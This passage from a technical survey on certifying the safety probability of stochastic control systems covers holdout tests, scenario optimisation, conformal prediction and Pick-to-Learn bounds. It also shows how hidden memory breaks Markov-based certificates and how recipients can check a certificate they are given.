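A thousand runs therefore give a bound of 0.977, slightly higher than the 0.975 that the robust Markov model proved with cells of width 0.02. But the 0.975 holds for every start between −0.25 and 0.25, and it is certain if the noise distribution is right. The 0.977 requires no knowledge of the noise, but it covers only the walk from 0.25, and one batch of runs in a hundred may give a bound that is too high. The runs don't show that the walk is symmetric and gets riskier toward the limits, but an engineer who knows this can extend the bound to the whole interval, since 0.25 is then a worst start.

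The bound can fail if the runs were also used to train or choose the controller. Suppose a team trains 100 controllers, each safe in 95 per cent of runs, tests each one on 100 runs and keeps the one with the best record. At least one controller will have no failures with probability 0.45. The exact bound for a clean record is 0.955, so the team would then certify a safety probability above the true value of 0.95. It could avoid this by testing the chosen controller on a fresh batch of runs, or by dividing $\delta$ by 100 to allow for the number of candidates, which lowers the bound for a clean record to 0.912.

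### The cost of rare failures

With no failures, the binomial equation becomes $(1-q)^N = \delta$. Certifying a failure probability below $p$ therefore takes

$$N \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p}$$

clean runs. At 99 per cent confidence, this is 459 runs for a limit of 1 per cent and about 4.6 million for a limit of one in a million. If each run is a ten-minute drone flight, 4.6 million of them would take nearly 88 years of continuous flying. Extra confidence is cheap by comparison. Reducing $\delta$ from 0.01 to $10^{-9}$ only multiplies the number of runs by 4.5.

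A controller must also be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure probability is half the limit of one in a million, it has only a 10 per cent chance of completing 4.6 million runs without a failure. For a 90 per cent chance, its failure probability must be about 44 times below the limit. A test that tolerates one failure needs 6.6 million runs, and the engineer has to choose that number before the test begins.

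### Holdout, scenarios and conformal prediction

The test described so far, called the holdout method, fixes the requirement in advance and counts how many runs violate it. Scenario optimisation and conformal prediction can also use the runs to choose the requirement. For the random walk, the requirement could be a minimum margin, where the margin is the smallest distance to a limit during a run.

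In scenario optimisation, each recorded run adds a constraint to a design problem, and the engineer may discard $k$ of the constraints to get a better design. For a convex problem with $n$ design parameters, the probability that a new run violates the design is at most $\varepsilon$, with confidence $1-\delta$, if

$$\binom{k+n-1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k+n-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le \delta.$$

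When the design is a single number, such as a margin, this reduces to the exact binomial bound. An engineer who decides beforehand to discard the 12 worst of 1,000 walks from 0.25 can use the margin of the 13th worst. A new walk then has at least that margin with probability at least 0.977.

Conformal prediction ranks the held-out runs by a score, such as how badly each violates the specification. If a new run comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance that it scores worse than all $N$ held-out runs is at most $1/(N+1)$. This probability is an average over random draws of both the held-out runs and the new run.

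The averaging matters in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, which simulates 1,000 runs of a car with a neural controller. All of them succeed, and the paper concludes that any further run will succeed "at 99.9% confidence". If a controller fails in 0.3 per cent of runs, about 5 per cent of batches of 1,000 will contain no failures, and each of those batches would lead to a claim of 99.9 per cent when the true figure is 99.7. The conformal theorem would still be correct because it averages over all batches, and the other 95 per cent would lead to weaker claims. At 99 per cent confidence, 1,000 runs without a failure support a lower bound of 0.995 on the probability of success, and a bound of 0.999 requires 4,603 such runs.

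Conformal prediction also has a version with a separate confidence level. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, compare it with the other two methods for estimating reachable sets, which are regions meant to contain the system's state at the end of a run. They point out that the user has to fix the conformal error rate before seeing the data. An engineer who first counts the failures and then picks the matching rate needs a bound that holds for every possible count, which means dividing $\delta$ by $N+1$. For 12 failures in 1,000 walks, this lowers the certified probability from 0.977 to about 0.966, but the resulting bounds hold for every margin at once, unlike the bound from a single holdout count.

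Their experiment used a chaotic oscillator and a strict $\delta$ of $10^{-9}$. With 1,500 test runs, the average bound on the probability of ending outside the estimated set was 0.0226 for the holdout method and 0.0280 for conformal prediction. With 15,000 runs, these averages fell to 0.0073 and 0.0084.

Dietrich and colleagues also state that conformal prediction and scenario optimisation give identical sets when their settings match. Their formula for matching the settings doesn't work as printed, because at any useful confidence it requires discarding a negative number of runs. But a simpler argument supports their conclusion. If both methods rank the runs by the same score and discard the same number, they get the same threshold, and the binomial equation gives the same bound for both.

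People often set up the two methods to give different guarantees. With 1,047 runs and a 95 per cent coverage target, conformal prediction shrank the oscillator's set by 3.2 units of area, while scenario optimisation shrank it by only 0.2. The conformal calculation could discard more runs because it allowed the true coverage to miss the target by up to five percentage points. With 72,347 runs, the two sets were nearly identical.

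Dietrich and colleagues recommend the holdout method for tight bounds with few assumptions, and scenario optimisation when the same data must provide both the set and its guarantee. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (2025) also found that holdout testing can greatly reduce the number of samples needed, particularly when runs are easy to collect.

### Certifying without setting data aside

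Every run kept for testing is one fewer for designing the controller, which matters when runs are expensive. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that uses all the data for both. It starts with an initial controller and checks it against every recorded case. If any case fails, the procedure moves the worst one into a training set, redesigns the controller using that set, and checks the remaining cases again. It stops when all the cases outside the training set pass.

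The guarantee depends on how many cases end up in the training set. If ten cases out of 1,000 are enough to determine the controller, the other 990 act much like test runs, although the procedure looked at them to decide what to add. The bound includes a penalty for this. With $k$ cases in the training set, the failure probability is at most the $\varepsilon$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N-k} \frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)^{j}}\binom{N-j}{k} = \frac{N}{\delta}\binom{N}{k}.$$

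For $N = 1{,}000$, $k = 10$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this gives about 0.025. The theorem holds for any design algorithm, including one with no guarantees of its own.

Paccagnan and colleagues tested the procedure, Pick-to-Learn, on a simulated drone with six state variables that had to reach a target within 64 steps while avoiding obstacles in gusty wind. For a single starting state and with 50 recorded gust sequences, Pick-to-Learn certified an average success probability of over 64 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for an interval Markov model built from the same data. Pick-to-Learn also used an interval model, but only to design the controller, so the intervals didn't have to contain the true probabilities with high confidence.

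They also estimated reachable sets for an oscillator from 2,000 samples. Pick-to-Learn bounded the probability of the oscillator ending outside the estimated set at 3.4 per cent on average, with 99 per cent confidence. For matching guarantees, the typical reachable set had an area of 0.36 with Pick-to-Learn, compared with 0.41 with either conformal prediction or a held-out test set.

Designing a controller with Pick-to-Learn requires known dynamics or a trustworthy simulator, in addition to a record of safe and failed runs. Each redesign changes the controller's actions, so the engineer has to work out what the new controller would have done under the recorded disturbances. The holdout method only requires running the final controller. Both methods require independent runs, but the disturbances within a run may depend on one another.

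### What an average can hide

If the starts are random, all these guarantees describe an average over starts. Suppose a robot moves around a room of 100 square metres and always falls down the stairs if it starts in one square metre, but never fails from anywhere else. With starts spread evenly over the floor, its average safety probability is 0.99. A test of 10,000 runs would produce about 100 failures and certify roughly 0.987. That certificate would be correct, but the robot would still fail every time for a user who always started it in that square metre.

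A test can miss a smaller region. If the dangerous region is a square 10 centimetres across, there is a 90 per cent chance that none of 1,000 test runs will start in it.

The engineer can instead divide the floor into 100 squares and certify each separately. To show with 99 per cent overall confidence that the safety probability is at least 0.99 in every square, the engineer needs 917 clean runs per square, or 91,700 in total, compared with 459 for the average over the whole room. This would expose the dangerous square metre if it coincided with one of the squares, but each guarantee is still an average over its square.

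Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, study the same problem for reachable sets of systems without noise. A set that contains 99 per cent of the final states can still miss a thin region far from the rest. To rule this out, they assume that the starting region has no thin spikes, that sampling reaches every part of it with a minimum density, and that the dynamics move neighbouring states apart at a limited rate $L$. They then prove that locating the whole reachable set to within a distance $r$ takes a number of samples that grows like

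$$\left(\frac{e^{LT}}{r}\right)^{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of state variables and $T$ is now the duration of the run. They also prove that no estimator based on independent samples can avoid this growth. For $LT = 1$, a starting region as large as a ball of radius $10r$ and $\delta = 0.01$, their lower limit is about 360 samples with two variables and 12 million with six. The horizon, which had dropped out of the average guarantee, returns in the exponent.

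### Why labels alone cannot certify every start

Collecting more labels cannot replace these assumptions when the starts form a continuous range. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved that a method that has to work for every possible system cannot compute a narrow interval for the safety probability at each start, however many labels it has. This holds even if the interval at a new random start only has to contain that start's true probability with probability at least $1-\alpha$, averaged over starts.

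Two hypothetical systems show why. In the first, every start leads to a safe run half the time. In the second, half of the starts always lead to safe runs and the other half always lead to failures, and the two kinds are mixed so finely that no pattern is visible. Since no start occurs twice in the data, the labels look like coin flips in both cases. A valid interval for the second system has to contain the true probability at the given start, which is either 0 or 1. The data don't distinguish the two systems, so the method's intervals for the first have to be just as wide.

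Barber also calculated how wide the intervals must be. If every start has the same failure probability $q$, with $q$ at most one half, their average length is at least

$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{2q} \quad \text{if } \alpha < q, \qquad \frac{q}{2\alpha} \quad \text{if } q \le \alpha < \tfrac12.$$

The number of runs does not appear in either formula. If every start had the walk's failure probability of 1.16 per cent, the average interval length would be at least 0.57 at 99 per cent coverage and at least 0.12 at 95 per cent.

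A lower bound on safety is an interval that ends at 1, so by Barber's theorem it must also contain the label of a new run from that start with probability at least $1-\alpha$. A failed run has label 0, which lies in the interval only if the bound is 0. If every start has a 2 per cent failure probability and $\alpha = 0.01$, the method must return a vacuous bound of 0 at least half the time.

For very safe systems, a guarantee on the average failure probability also limits the risk for most starts. If the average is at most 0.0001, then by Markov's inequality at most 1 per cent of starts can have a failure probability above 0.01, though the engineer cannot tell which starts those are. Certifying that average takes about 46,000 clean runs. Without further assumptions, a better method could improve little on this argument, because when all starts are equally risky, the interval it gives is only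 twice Barber's minimum length.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, looked for other relaxations that are stronger than an average guarantee but weaker than one for each individual point. One option is a coverage guarantee that holds for every sufficiently large group of points at once, but they proved that this too puts a lower limit on the length of the intervals. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes several later attempts to find a workable compromise.

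The impossibility disappears if the engineer knows how smooth the safety probability is. A known Lipschitz constant makes labels from nearby starts informative, and the error of a nearest-neighbour estimate then shrinks like $N^{-1/(d+2)}$ for $d$ state variables. With six variables, halving the error takes 256 times as many runs. If the slope of the safety probability also changes at a limited rate, the error shrinks like $N^{-2/(d+4)}$, and halving it takes 32 times as many. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, note that intervals can shrink at these rates only if the degree of smoothness is known in advance. Data can't establish the degree of smoothness, for the same reason they can't distinguish the two systems above.

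The random walk's Gaussian steps give it a known Lipschitz constant of about 4. The engineer can therefore test 100 evenly spaced starts between −0.25 and 0.25 and subtract 0.01 to cover the gaps. With 10,000 runs from each start and $\delta$ divided by 100, this certifies a safety probability of about 0.97 for the whole interval. The method needs a million runs to roughly match the bound from the robust Markov model, and the engineer still has to know the noise to get the constant.

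Intervals can also shrink if there are only finitely many possible starts, such as the docking bays of a warehouse robot. Lee and Barber prove that for $M$ equally likely starts, the shortest possible intervals have length proportional to $M^{1/4}/N^{1/2}$. They shrink as long as $M$ is much smaller than $N^2$, even if most starts never appear in the data, because some starts then occur twice. When two runs from the same start have different outcomes, the engineer knows that that start's safety probability is neither 0 nor 1. Knowing how often each start occurs does not help shorten the intervals.

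### Proving safety from each sampled start

Another way to get more from a sample is to replace each simulated run with a proof. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this for neural controllers that steer by camera. The vehicle's motion is known, but the images depend on lighting, road texture and other conditions that nobody can list. Ma and colleagues draw starting states at random and try to prove that the vehicle stays in its lane from each one, whatever the conditions.

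The proof uses a second neural network that generates a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels from the vehicle's state and ten numbers that represent the surroundings. From a sampled start, a verification tool bounds all the images this network can produce, then all the actions the controller can take in response, and finally all the states the vehicle can reach. It repeats this for $K$ steps. The start counts as verified if every reachable state is in the lane.

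If $v$ of $N$ sampled starts pass, then with confidence $1 - \delta$ the probability that a new random start is safe for all $K$ steps is at least

$$\frac{v}{N} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

This is Hoeffding's bound, with a 2 in the logarithm because the proof also limits errors in the other direction. Ma and colleagues used 2,000 starts, so at 99 per cent confidence the formula subtracts 0.036, and the bound can't exceed 0.964 even if every start passes. The exact binomial bound would give 0.998 in that case, with no extra computation.

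They applied the method to a simulated taxiing aircraft, a simulated car and a real one-tenth-scale model car. Controllers trained to be easy to verify had clearly higher certified probabilities than those from three other safe-learning methods. The bound is still an average over starting states, so it could hide a dangerous region like the one near the stairs. It doesn't average over conditions, however, because a verified starting state is safe in every condition the image generator covers. A starting state that fails verification may also be safe, since the tool overestimates the set of reachable states.

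The guarantee relies on the assumption that every real camera image is within a fixed distance of some image the generator can produce. Ma and colleagues argue that enough training data and a rich enough network make this reasonable, but they give no measured value for the distance. For the real car, they adapted the generator with only 400 hand-labelled images. The proofs would not cover, for example, glare from low sun that is unlike anything the generator can produce.

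The method would certify nothing for the random walk, because no start is safe with certainty. An engineer could instead prove a lower bound on the safety probability from each sampled start, for example with a barrier certificate. The average of those bounds, minus the same margin, would be a valid lower bound on the average safety probability, because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any independent numbers between 0 and 1.

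## When the measured state does not determine the future

Barrier certificates and robust Markov models assume that the next state depends only on the present state and chance. This may be true of a complete description of the machine and its surroundings, but engineers work with the variables their sensors measure. If something unmeasured affects the future and lasts for more than one step, earlier measurements give clues about it, so the measured state lacks the Markov property.

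| Cause | What the measured state leaves out |
|---|---|
| Controller with memory, such as a recurrent neural network | The controller's internal memory |
| Filter that smooths noisy measurements | The filter's running average |
| Delay between a decision and its effect | Commands that have not yet taken effect |
| Motor that responds slowly | The motor's actual speed |
| Wind that lasts for many steps | The present wind speed |
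| Camera that misplaces a lane marking for as long as the sun is low | The present size of the error |

Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the underlying process can remain Markov even when the observations are not. If a sensor's error drifts slowly, the true state and the present error together determine the distribution of what comes next, but the controller receives only their sum.

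Even sensor errors that are independent from step to step can cause the problem. Suppose a sensor reports the random walk's position with an independent error of about 0.1. If it reads 0.2 three times and then 0.5, part of the jump is probably error, and the next reading will probably be lower. After four readings of 0.5, there is no reason to expect a drop.

The certificate methods state this requirement. Casablanca and colleagues base LUCID's statistical guarantees on data in which the full state is observable, and they allow the controller to be any black-box function that produces actions. A recurrent network fits that description only if the state includes the network's memory, because otherwise the same measured state can lead to different actions.

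### The step that fails

The supermartingale proof of the barrier bound needs the inequality

$$\mathbb{E}[B(x_{t+1}) \mid x_0, x_1, \ldots, x_t] \le B(x_t) + \beta$$

for every past that a safe run can have. The engineer checks a different one:

$$\mathbb{E}[B(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t = x] \le B(x) + \beta.$$

The expectation in the second inequality is an average over all pasts that could have led to $x$. If the process is Markov, every past gives the same value, so the two conditions agree. Otherwise, the average can stay below the limit even though the value for some pasts exceeds it.

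Neustroev lists four ingredients of such a proof: the function, the dynamics, a rule for when to stop the process, and a filtration, which specifies what an observer knows at each time. The function alone does not determine the other three. In the usual proof, the observer knows the whole past, but the engineer's check uses only the present state.

Suppose that wind moves the random walk by the same amount at every step of a run, and that this amount varies between runs with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. A walk that has just moved from 0.25 to 0.35 will move to 0.45 next, which raises the barrier $x^2$ by 0.08. A check that uses only the position 0.35 averages over all possible wind effects and gives an expected rise of 0.01.

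The dynamic programming recursion has the same flaw, because it assigns one failure probability to each state at each step. A walk at 0.15 after one step may have started at 0.05 with a gust of 0.1, in which case it passes the upper limit at step 10. It may also have started at 0.25 with a gust of −0.1, in which case it is still safe at −0.75 when the run ends. The recursion assigns both walks the same failure probability, $V_1(0.15)$, although the first fails and the second does not.

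### A gust that lasts

With a constant gust $w$, a walk that starts at 0.25 ends at $0.25 + 10w$. It stays between −1 and 1 if $w$ is between −0.125 and 0.075, which has probability 0.668. The original walk, with a new gust at each step, has a safety probability of 0.988.

An engineer who records single transitions from independently drawn states cannot tell these two systems apart, however many transitions are collected. In both systems, each recorded transition has its own gust with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, so the data have the same distribution. The methods of the earlier sections would therefore issue the same certificates as before.

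The table also includes an intermediate case, in which each gust has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before it.

| | Independent gusts | Correlation 0.5 | Constant gust |
|---|---|---|---|
| True safety probability from 0.25 | 0.988 | Between 0.84 and 0.92 | 0.668 |
| Degree-4 polynomial barrier, 0.8275 | Sound | Sound | False |
| Cells of width 0.02, 0.975 | Sound | False | False |

Positively correlated gusts cancel each other less than independent gusts do. At a correlation of 0.5, the total movement over ten steps has a standard deviation of 0.51, compared with 0.32 for independent gusts, and 7.8 per cent of walks starting from 0.25 end outside the limits. A walk crosses a limit on an outward gust, which makes the next gusts more likely to point outward too. It therefore has at least an even chance of ending outside, so the share of walks that leave at any point is at most twice the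 share that end outside.

The barrier certificate remains true at this correlation only because its bound was so loose. The fine grid is more accurate but gives a false certificate, because a tighter bound leaves less margin for errors in its assumptions.

With a constant gust, a walk that has nearly reached the upper limit usually has an upward gust, so transitions recorded during complete runs would instead show an outward drift near that limit. A Markov model fitted to these transitions would predict a higher probability of crossing the limit, but its predictions would depend on the starting states and run lengths the engineer used.

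### When the error goes the other way

Ignoring memory can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. If each gust tends to reverse the previous one, with a correlation of −0.5, the walk starting at 0.25 stays safe for ten steps with probability above 0.999, so the 0.975 certificate is sound.

A hidden fault can have a similar effect. Suppose 10 per cent of a robot's runs have a fault that causes failure with probability 0.1 at each step, and the other runs never fail. The probability of staying safe for 20 steps is $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.9^{20}$, or 0.912. At the first step, 1 per cent of all runs fail. A Markov model fitted to first steps applies that risk at every step, so it predicts $0.99^{20}$, or 0.818.

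The model is too pessimistic because it gives every run the average risk at every step. Faulty runs tend to fail early, and the runs that remain are mostly sound. After ten safe steps, the chance that a run has the fault has fallen from 10 to 3.7 per cent, so the risk at the next step is 0.37 per cent instead of the model's 1 per cent.

This holds generally when the risk per step, $q$, differs between runs but stays constant within each run. The true safety probability is then the average of $(1-q)^T$ over runs, which is at least $(1-\bar q)^T$, where $\bar q$ is the average risk. The result does not cover the constant gust, because the gust moves the walk toward the limit over several steps instead of causing failure with a fixed probability at each step.

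The choice of data can reverse the direction of the error, even for the fault. If an engineer pools all the steps from many 20-step runs, the surviving runs contribute most of the data, and the average risk per step is only 0.47 per cent. The table compares the two models with the true safety probability.

| Steps | True safety probability | Model from first steps | Model from all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
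| 5 | 0.959 | 0.951 | 0.977 |
| 20 | 0.912 | 0.818 | 0.911 |
| 100 | 0.900 | 0.366 | 0.627 |

The pooled model is almost exact at 20 steps, the length of the runs that produced its data, but it overestimates the safety probability at 5 steps and greatly underestimates it at 100. A good match at one horizon is therefore weak evidence of accuracy at others.

### What whole runs still capture

A direct estimator uses only whether each run was safe, regardless of the cause. With the constant gust, 66.8 per cent of runs from 0.25 are safe. A typical batch of 10,000 runs, each with its own gust, gives a lower bound of about 0.657 on the safety probability at 99 per cent confidence. The engineer does not need to know that the gust exists. The guarantee of Paccagnan and colleagues therefore requires independence between runs, but not between the disturbances within a run.

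Romao, Schön and Soudjani test their direct method on a quadrotor with a neural controller. On a real quadrotor, the Markov property can fail for several reasons at once. The rotors need time to reach the speed the controller requests, the onboard computer filters its tilt estimate, and gusts can last for many control steps. A one-step model would need to include all of these effects, but the label of a recorded flight already reflects them.

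The direct estimate averages over the hidden conditions present when the engineer collected the data. On a day when the wind pushes the walk by +0.1 at every step, each run from 0.25 reaches 0.95 at step 7 and leaves the safe set at step 8. The figure of 0.668 is still correct as an average over gusts, but it does not help someone using the system that day. If the wind is usually stronger where the system will operate than at the test site, the average itself is wrong.

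Hidden conditions can also make the runs depend on one another. Suppose the engineer does all 1,000 test runs from 0.25 in one afternoon, with the same gust throughout. Then either every run is safe, with probability 0.668, or every run fails. If they are all safe, the binomial calculation certifies a safety probability of 0.995 at a supposed confidence of 99 per cent, so this procedure issues a false certificate about two times in three. If the gust changes only from day to day, 10,000 runs from 0.25 over 100 days contain no more information than one run per day.

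An estimate for a starting state also does not apply to a run that reaches the same state later. A walk that starts at −0.25 with a gust of 0.1 is at 0.25 after five steps. The direct estimate for a fresh start at 0.25 gives it a 66.8 per cent chance of staying safe for another ten steps, but it will leave the safe set after eight more. Anyone who uses the estimate to monitor a running system has to train it on states from the middle of runs, together with enough of the history that led to them.

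### Adding memory to the state

The standard fix is to add the missing variable to the state. For the constant gust, the new state consists of the position and the gust, which restores the Markov property. If the engineer cannot measure the gust, the last two positions work just as well, because their difference is the gust.

Once the state includes the gust, each run starts from a position and a gust, which together determine whether the walk stays safe for ten steps. Some gusts make the walk unsafe, so a certificate that has to hold for every possible gust is vacuous. The engineer can restrict the claim to gusts between −0.075 and 0.075, for which every starting position between −0.25 and 0.25 is safe. Otherwise, the engineer must supply a probability distribution for the gust and average over it, which gives a safety probability of 0.668 for a walk starting at 0.25.

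For gusts with a correlation of 0.5, the state consists of the position and the last gust. The time-varying barrier from the section on long horizons still works if its formula includes the gust. Averaged over the first gust, it gives a sound lower bound of 0.844 on the safety probability.

Each step of delay adds a variable for every command. A drone with six state variables and four motor commands therefore needs 18 variables to account for a three-step delay. With ten divisions per variable, the grid grows from $10^6$ cells to $10^{18}$.

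A robust Markov model can also fix this problem, without adding variables. Its proof still works without the Markov property if the set of transition probabilities at each state contains the true distribution of the next state after every possible past. Suppose the walk has its usual independent steps plus a hidden drift of at most 0.02 per step in either direction. The engineer can calculate the safety probability assuming the worst drift within that range at every step. For a walk that starts at 0.25, this gives a safety probability of about 0.95, which holds however the drift changes over time.

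This works well only when the hidden effect is small. When the gust is constant, one past step reveals it exactly, so the set would have to include every possible gust, and the bound would fall to zero. The engineer must also justify the limit on the drift, which cannot be inferred from single transitions from independent states.

### Remembering past cells

Sometimes the sensors report only which cell the system is in, and the sequence of cells is generally not Markov even if the exact state is. The interval models described earlier allow for this, but building them requires knowing how the exact state moves. *Memory-dependent abstractions of stochastic systems through the lens of transfer operators* (Banse, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues, 2025) instead builds a Markov chain whose states are sequences of the last $\ell$ cells. With $n$ cells, the chain needs up to $n^{\ell+1}$ transition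 probabilities. For 25 cells, that is 625 with a memory of one cell, 15,625 with two and 390,625 with three.

They tested the idea on a linear system with two variables. With 25 cells, a longer memory brought the predicted distribution of the state closer to the true one at most time steps. They also compared a model with 729 cells and no extra memory to one with 81 cells and a memory of two. Both have 531,441 transition probabilities, and the coarser model with more memory was more accurate. The evidence is limited because the probabilities came from a single run of 100,000 steps, so many of them must rest on few observations or none.

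Banse and colleagues also prove a bound on the error, but say that it often exceeds 1, the largest possible error. The bound covers the distribution of the state at a single moment, whereas a safety certificate concerns every step of a run. They assume that the system settles into the same long-run distribution from any starting state, and they use that distribution to calculate the transition probabilities. The random walk never settles like this. Memory-dependent models can improve predictions, but they do not yet provide useful safety certificates.

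The amount of memory can vary across the state space. Banse, Romao and colleagues (2022) built a sequence of chains with increasing memory from samples of a black-box system in *Data-driven memory-dependent abstractions of dynamical systems*. They warned that a Markov chain can have properties that the original system lacks. In *Data-driven memory-dependent abstractions of dynamical systems via a Cantor-Kantorovich metric*, Banse, Romao and colleagues (2024) extended the approach by adding detail only in selected regions of the state space, so the number of entries grows more slowly.

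### Inferring what the sensors miss

A hidden Markov model includes the true state and treats sensor readings as evidence about it. After each reading, it updates the probability of every hidden state. In the faulty robot example, this calculation lowered the probability of a fault from 10 to 3.7 per cent after ten safe steps.

Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, use an interval version, in which each transition probability is known only to lie between two limits. Their monitor uses the readings so far to compute the highest risk of a future failure under any model within those limits. They prove that the time this takes grows polynomially with the number of readings. If the true model lies within the limits, the monitor never reports a lower risk than an ideal monitor would from the same readings.

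In one of their simulations, a robot observes another robot's position and has to judge the risk of a collision. An ordinary hidden Markov model, which uses single estimates instead of intervals, underestimated the risk for almost half of the recorded sequences. The interval model overestimated it nearly every time. The interval monitor was also slower, taking 20 milliseconds per estimate on a larger version with 2,161 states, compared with 1.8 milliseconds for the ordinary one. For a model of airport traffic with 21,520 states, the computation did not finish within 12 hours.

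The engineer still has to know which hidden variables matter and record them during training, usually in a simulator. Skurka and colleagues prove that their intervals converge to the true probabilities as the data grow if the model has the same states as the real system, but the proof gives no confidence level for a finite sample. It also does not apply to the "coarse" models they trained, which lacked some of the variables. With one of these, a model of snakes and ladders, the interval monitor substantially underestimated some risks.

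Very strict safety requirements are also hard to meet with methods that infer a person's intention, such as whether a driver will yield, and then plan for it. If the permitted failure probability is $10^{-8}$, the inference can be wrong no more often than that. *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* (2021) argues that human behaviour often varies too much for inference to be this reliable.

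Such certainty can take many steps to reach. In the faulty robot example, the probability of a fault falls below one in a thousand after 45 safe steps, and below $10^{-8}$ after 154. A monitor that includes both possibilities in its calculation does not have to wait for that certainty, but its risk estimate stays higher in the meantime.

### Testing the Markov property

A state's lack of the Markov property can be detected from complete runs but not from disconnected transitions, which contain no history. With the constant gust, three consecutive positions from each of a few runs would be enough, since each movement exactly repeats the one before.

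Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, developed a test for less obvious cases. One learned model predicts the next state from the present state and action, and another predicts the previous state and action. If the Markov property holds, the errors of the two models are unrelated, so their product should average to zero. The test checks this average for many functions of the state and for different gaps in time. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as testing, for each gap in turn, whether the earlier observation still helps predict the later one once the observations between them are known.

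The test can also help the engineer choose how much memory to add. The engineer tests the present measurement alone, then the last two, then the last three, and stops when the test no longer finds a violation. Shi and colleagues warn that if the system has a hidden state, a finite number of past measurements generally does not restore the Markov property exactly. Each older measurement still contains a little information about the hidden state, although usually less the older it is.

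Their theory assumes that the distribution of states does not change over time. Safety runs often violate this because they start in a small set of states, spread out and stop at failure. *Testing for the Markov Property in Time Series* (2023) also reports that the 2020 test can raise too many false alarms on time series, and proposes a replacement based on generative neural networks.

A false alarm leads the engineer to add unnecessary state variables, but a missed violation can lead to a false certificate. Mysore's experiments suggest that violations are easy to miss. Mysore used a score that measures how much past observations improve the prediction of the next one, after a first model removes whatever the present observation can predict. Mysore added increasingly time-correlated sensor noise to six simulated systems, using controllers from up to three training methods for each.

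The score rose with the correlation in 7 of the 16 combinations, mostly those with many state variables, and fell in 8. In the simpler systems, the first model accounted for part of the effect that the second was supposed to detect. Controllers trained with the noise earned significantly lower rewards in 13 of the 16 combinations. Memory may not be the only reason, because the formula for the noise also increases its variance as the correlation rises. At the highest setting, the variance is more than five times its value without correlation.

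The score was more useful in another experiment, where Mysore hid part of the state of a cart balancing a pole. The score detected the problem, and a controller that also received past observations recovered all the lost performance.

Passing a test can limit how strong a particular kind of dependence is likely to be, but it does not prove that the Markov property holds. With 1,000 pairs of consecutive gusts, the estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.03, so a test could easily miss a true correlation of 0.05. That correlation would raise the ten-step failure probability of the walk from 1.2 to about 1.5 per cent, and the certificate of 0.975 would still be sound. A correlation of 0.5 would make the certificate false, but a test on the same data would almost certainly detect a correlation that large.

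The hidden fault is harder to find because a faulty run's recorded states look the same as a healthy run's until it fails. A test that compares successive states therefore cannot detect it. The only sign is that the failure rate falls as runs continue, from 1 per cent of the remaining runs at the first step to 0.15 per cent at the twentieth. In 1,000 runs, that means about ten failures at the first step and one or two at the last.

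## Checking a certificate before relying on it

The recipient of a certificate usually did not build it. Running the closed loop is a quick first check that does not rely on the certificate's argument.

### Trying to refute the bound

Suppose someone receives a certificate that the random walk stays safe for ten steps with probability at least 0.975 from every start between −0.25 and 0.25. The recipient picks the start that looks worst, here 0.25, and runs the real system from it many times. The exact binomial calculation that gave lower bounds on the safety probability also gives upper bounds. If the upper bound at 99 per cent confidence is below 0.975, the recipient rejects the certificate.

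When the gust lasts for a whole run, the true safety probability is 0.668, so typically about 200 of 300 runs are safe. The upper confidence limit on the safety probability is then about 0.73, which refutes both the lower bound of 0.975 and the looser one of 0.8375 from the barrier $x^2$. Even 20 runs would refute the 0.975 bound about 94 per cent of the time, because four failures are enough.

A true certificate fails this test at most one time in a hundred. But if the recipient tests 50 starts at that level, a true certificate could fail at least one of the tests up to 40 per cent of the time. It is safer to search roughly for the worst start and then test that one with fresh runs. If the certificate guarantees only an average over starts, the recipient has to draw the starts from the stated distribution, because one bad start does not contradict an average. In either case, hidden conditions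 such as the wind must vary between runs as they will in use.

Passing the test proves much less than failing it. If the true safety probability is 0.96, we would expect 12 failures in 300 runs, but the test rejects the certified value of 0.975 only if there are at least 15. The false certificate therefore passes more than three times in four. If the true probability is 0.965, a 90% chance of detecting the error requires about 3,600 runs.

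Suppose 7 of the 300 runs fail, about as many as expected if the safety probability is 0.975. By themselves, these runs support a lower bound of only 0.947. Any higher bound in the certificate depends on its argument, so the recipient has to check the argument too.

### Checking the proof

Checking a barrier function is easier than finding one, and it does not require trusting the program that found it. The recipient of a certificate should therefore ask for the function and recompute $\eta$ and $\beta$. For the barrier $x^2$, the calculation needs only a few exact fractions.

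Polynomials from a solver need more care because solvers work with rounded numbers. To show that a polynomial $p$ is a sum of squares, the solver writes it as $m(x)^{\top} Q\, m(x)$, where $m(x)$ is a list of monomials and $Q$ is a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. With rounding, the two expressions agree only up to a small tolerance, so $p$ may be slightly negative somewhere.

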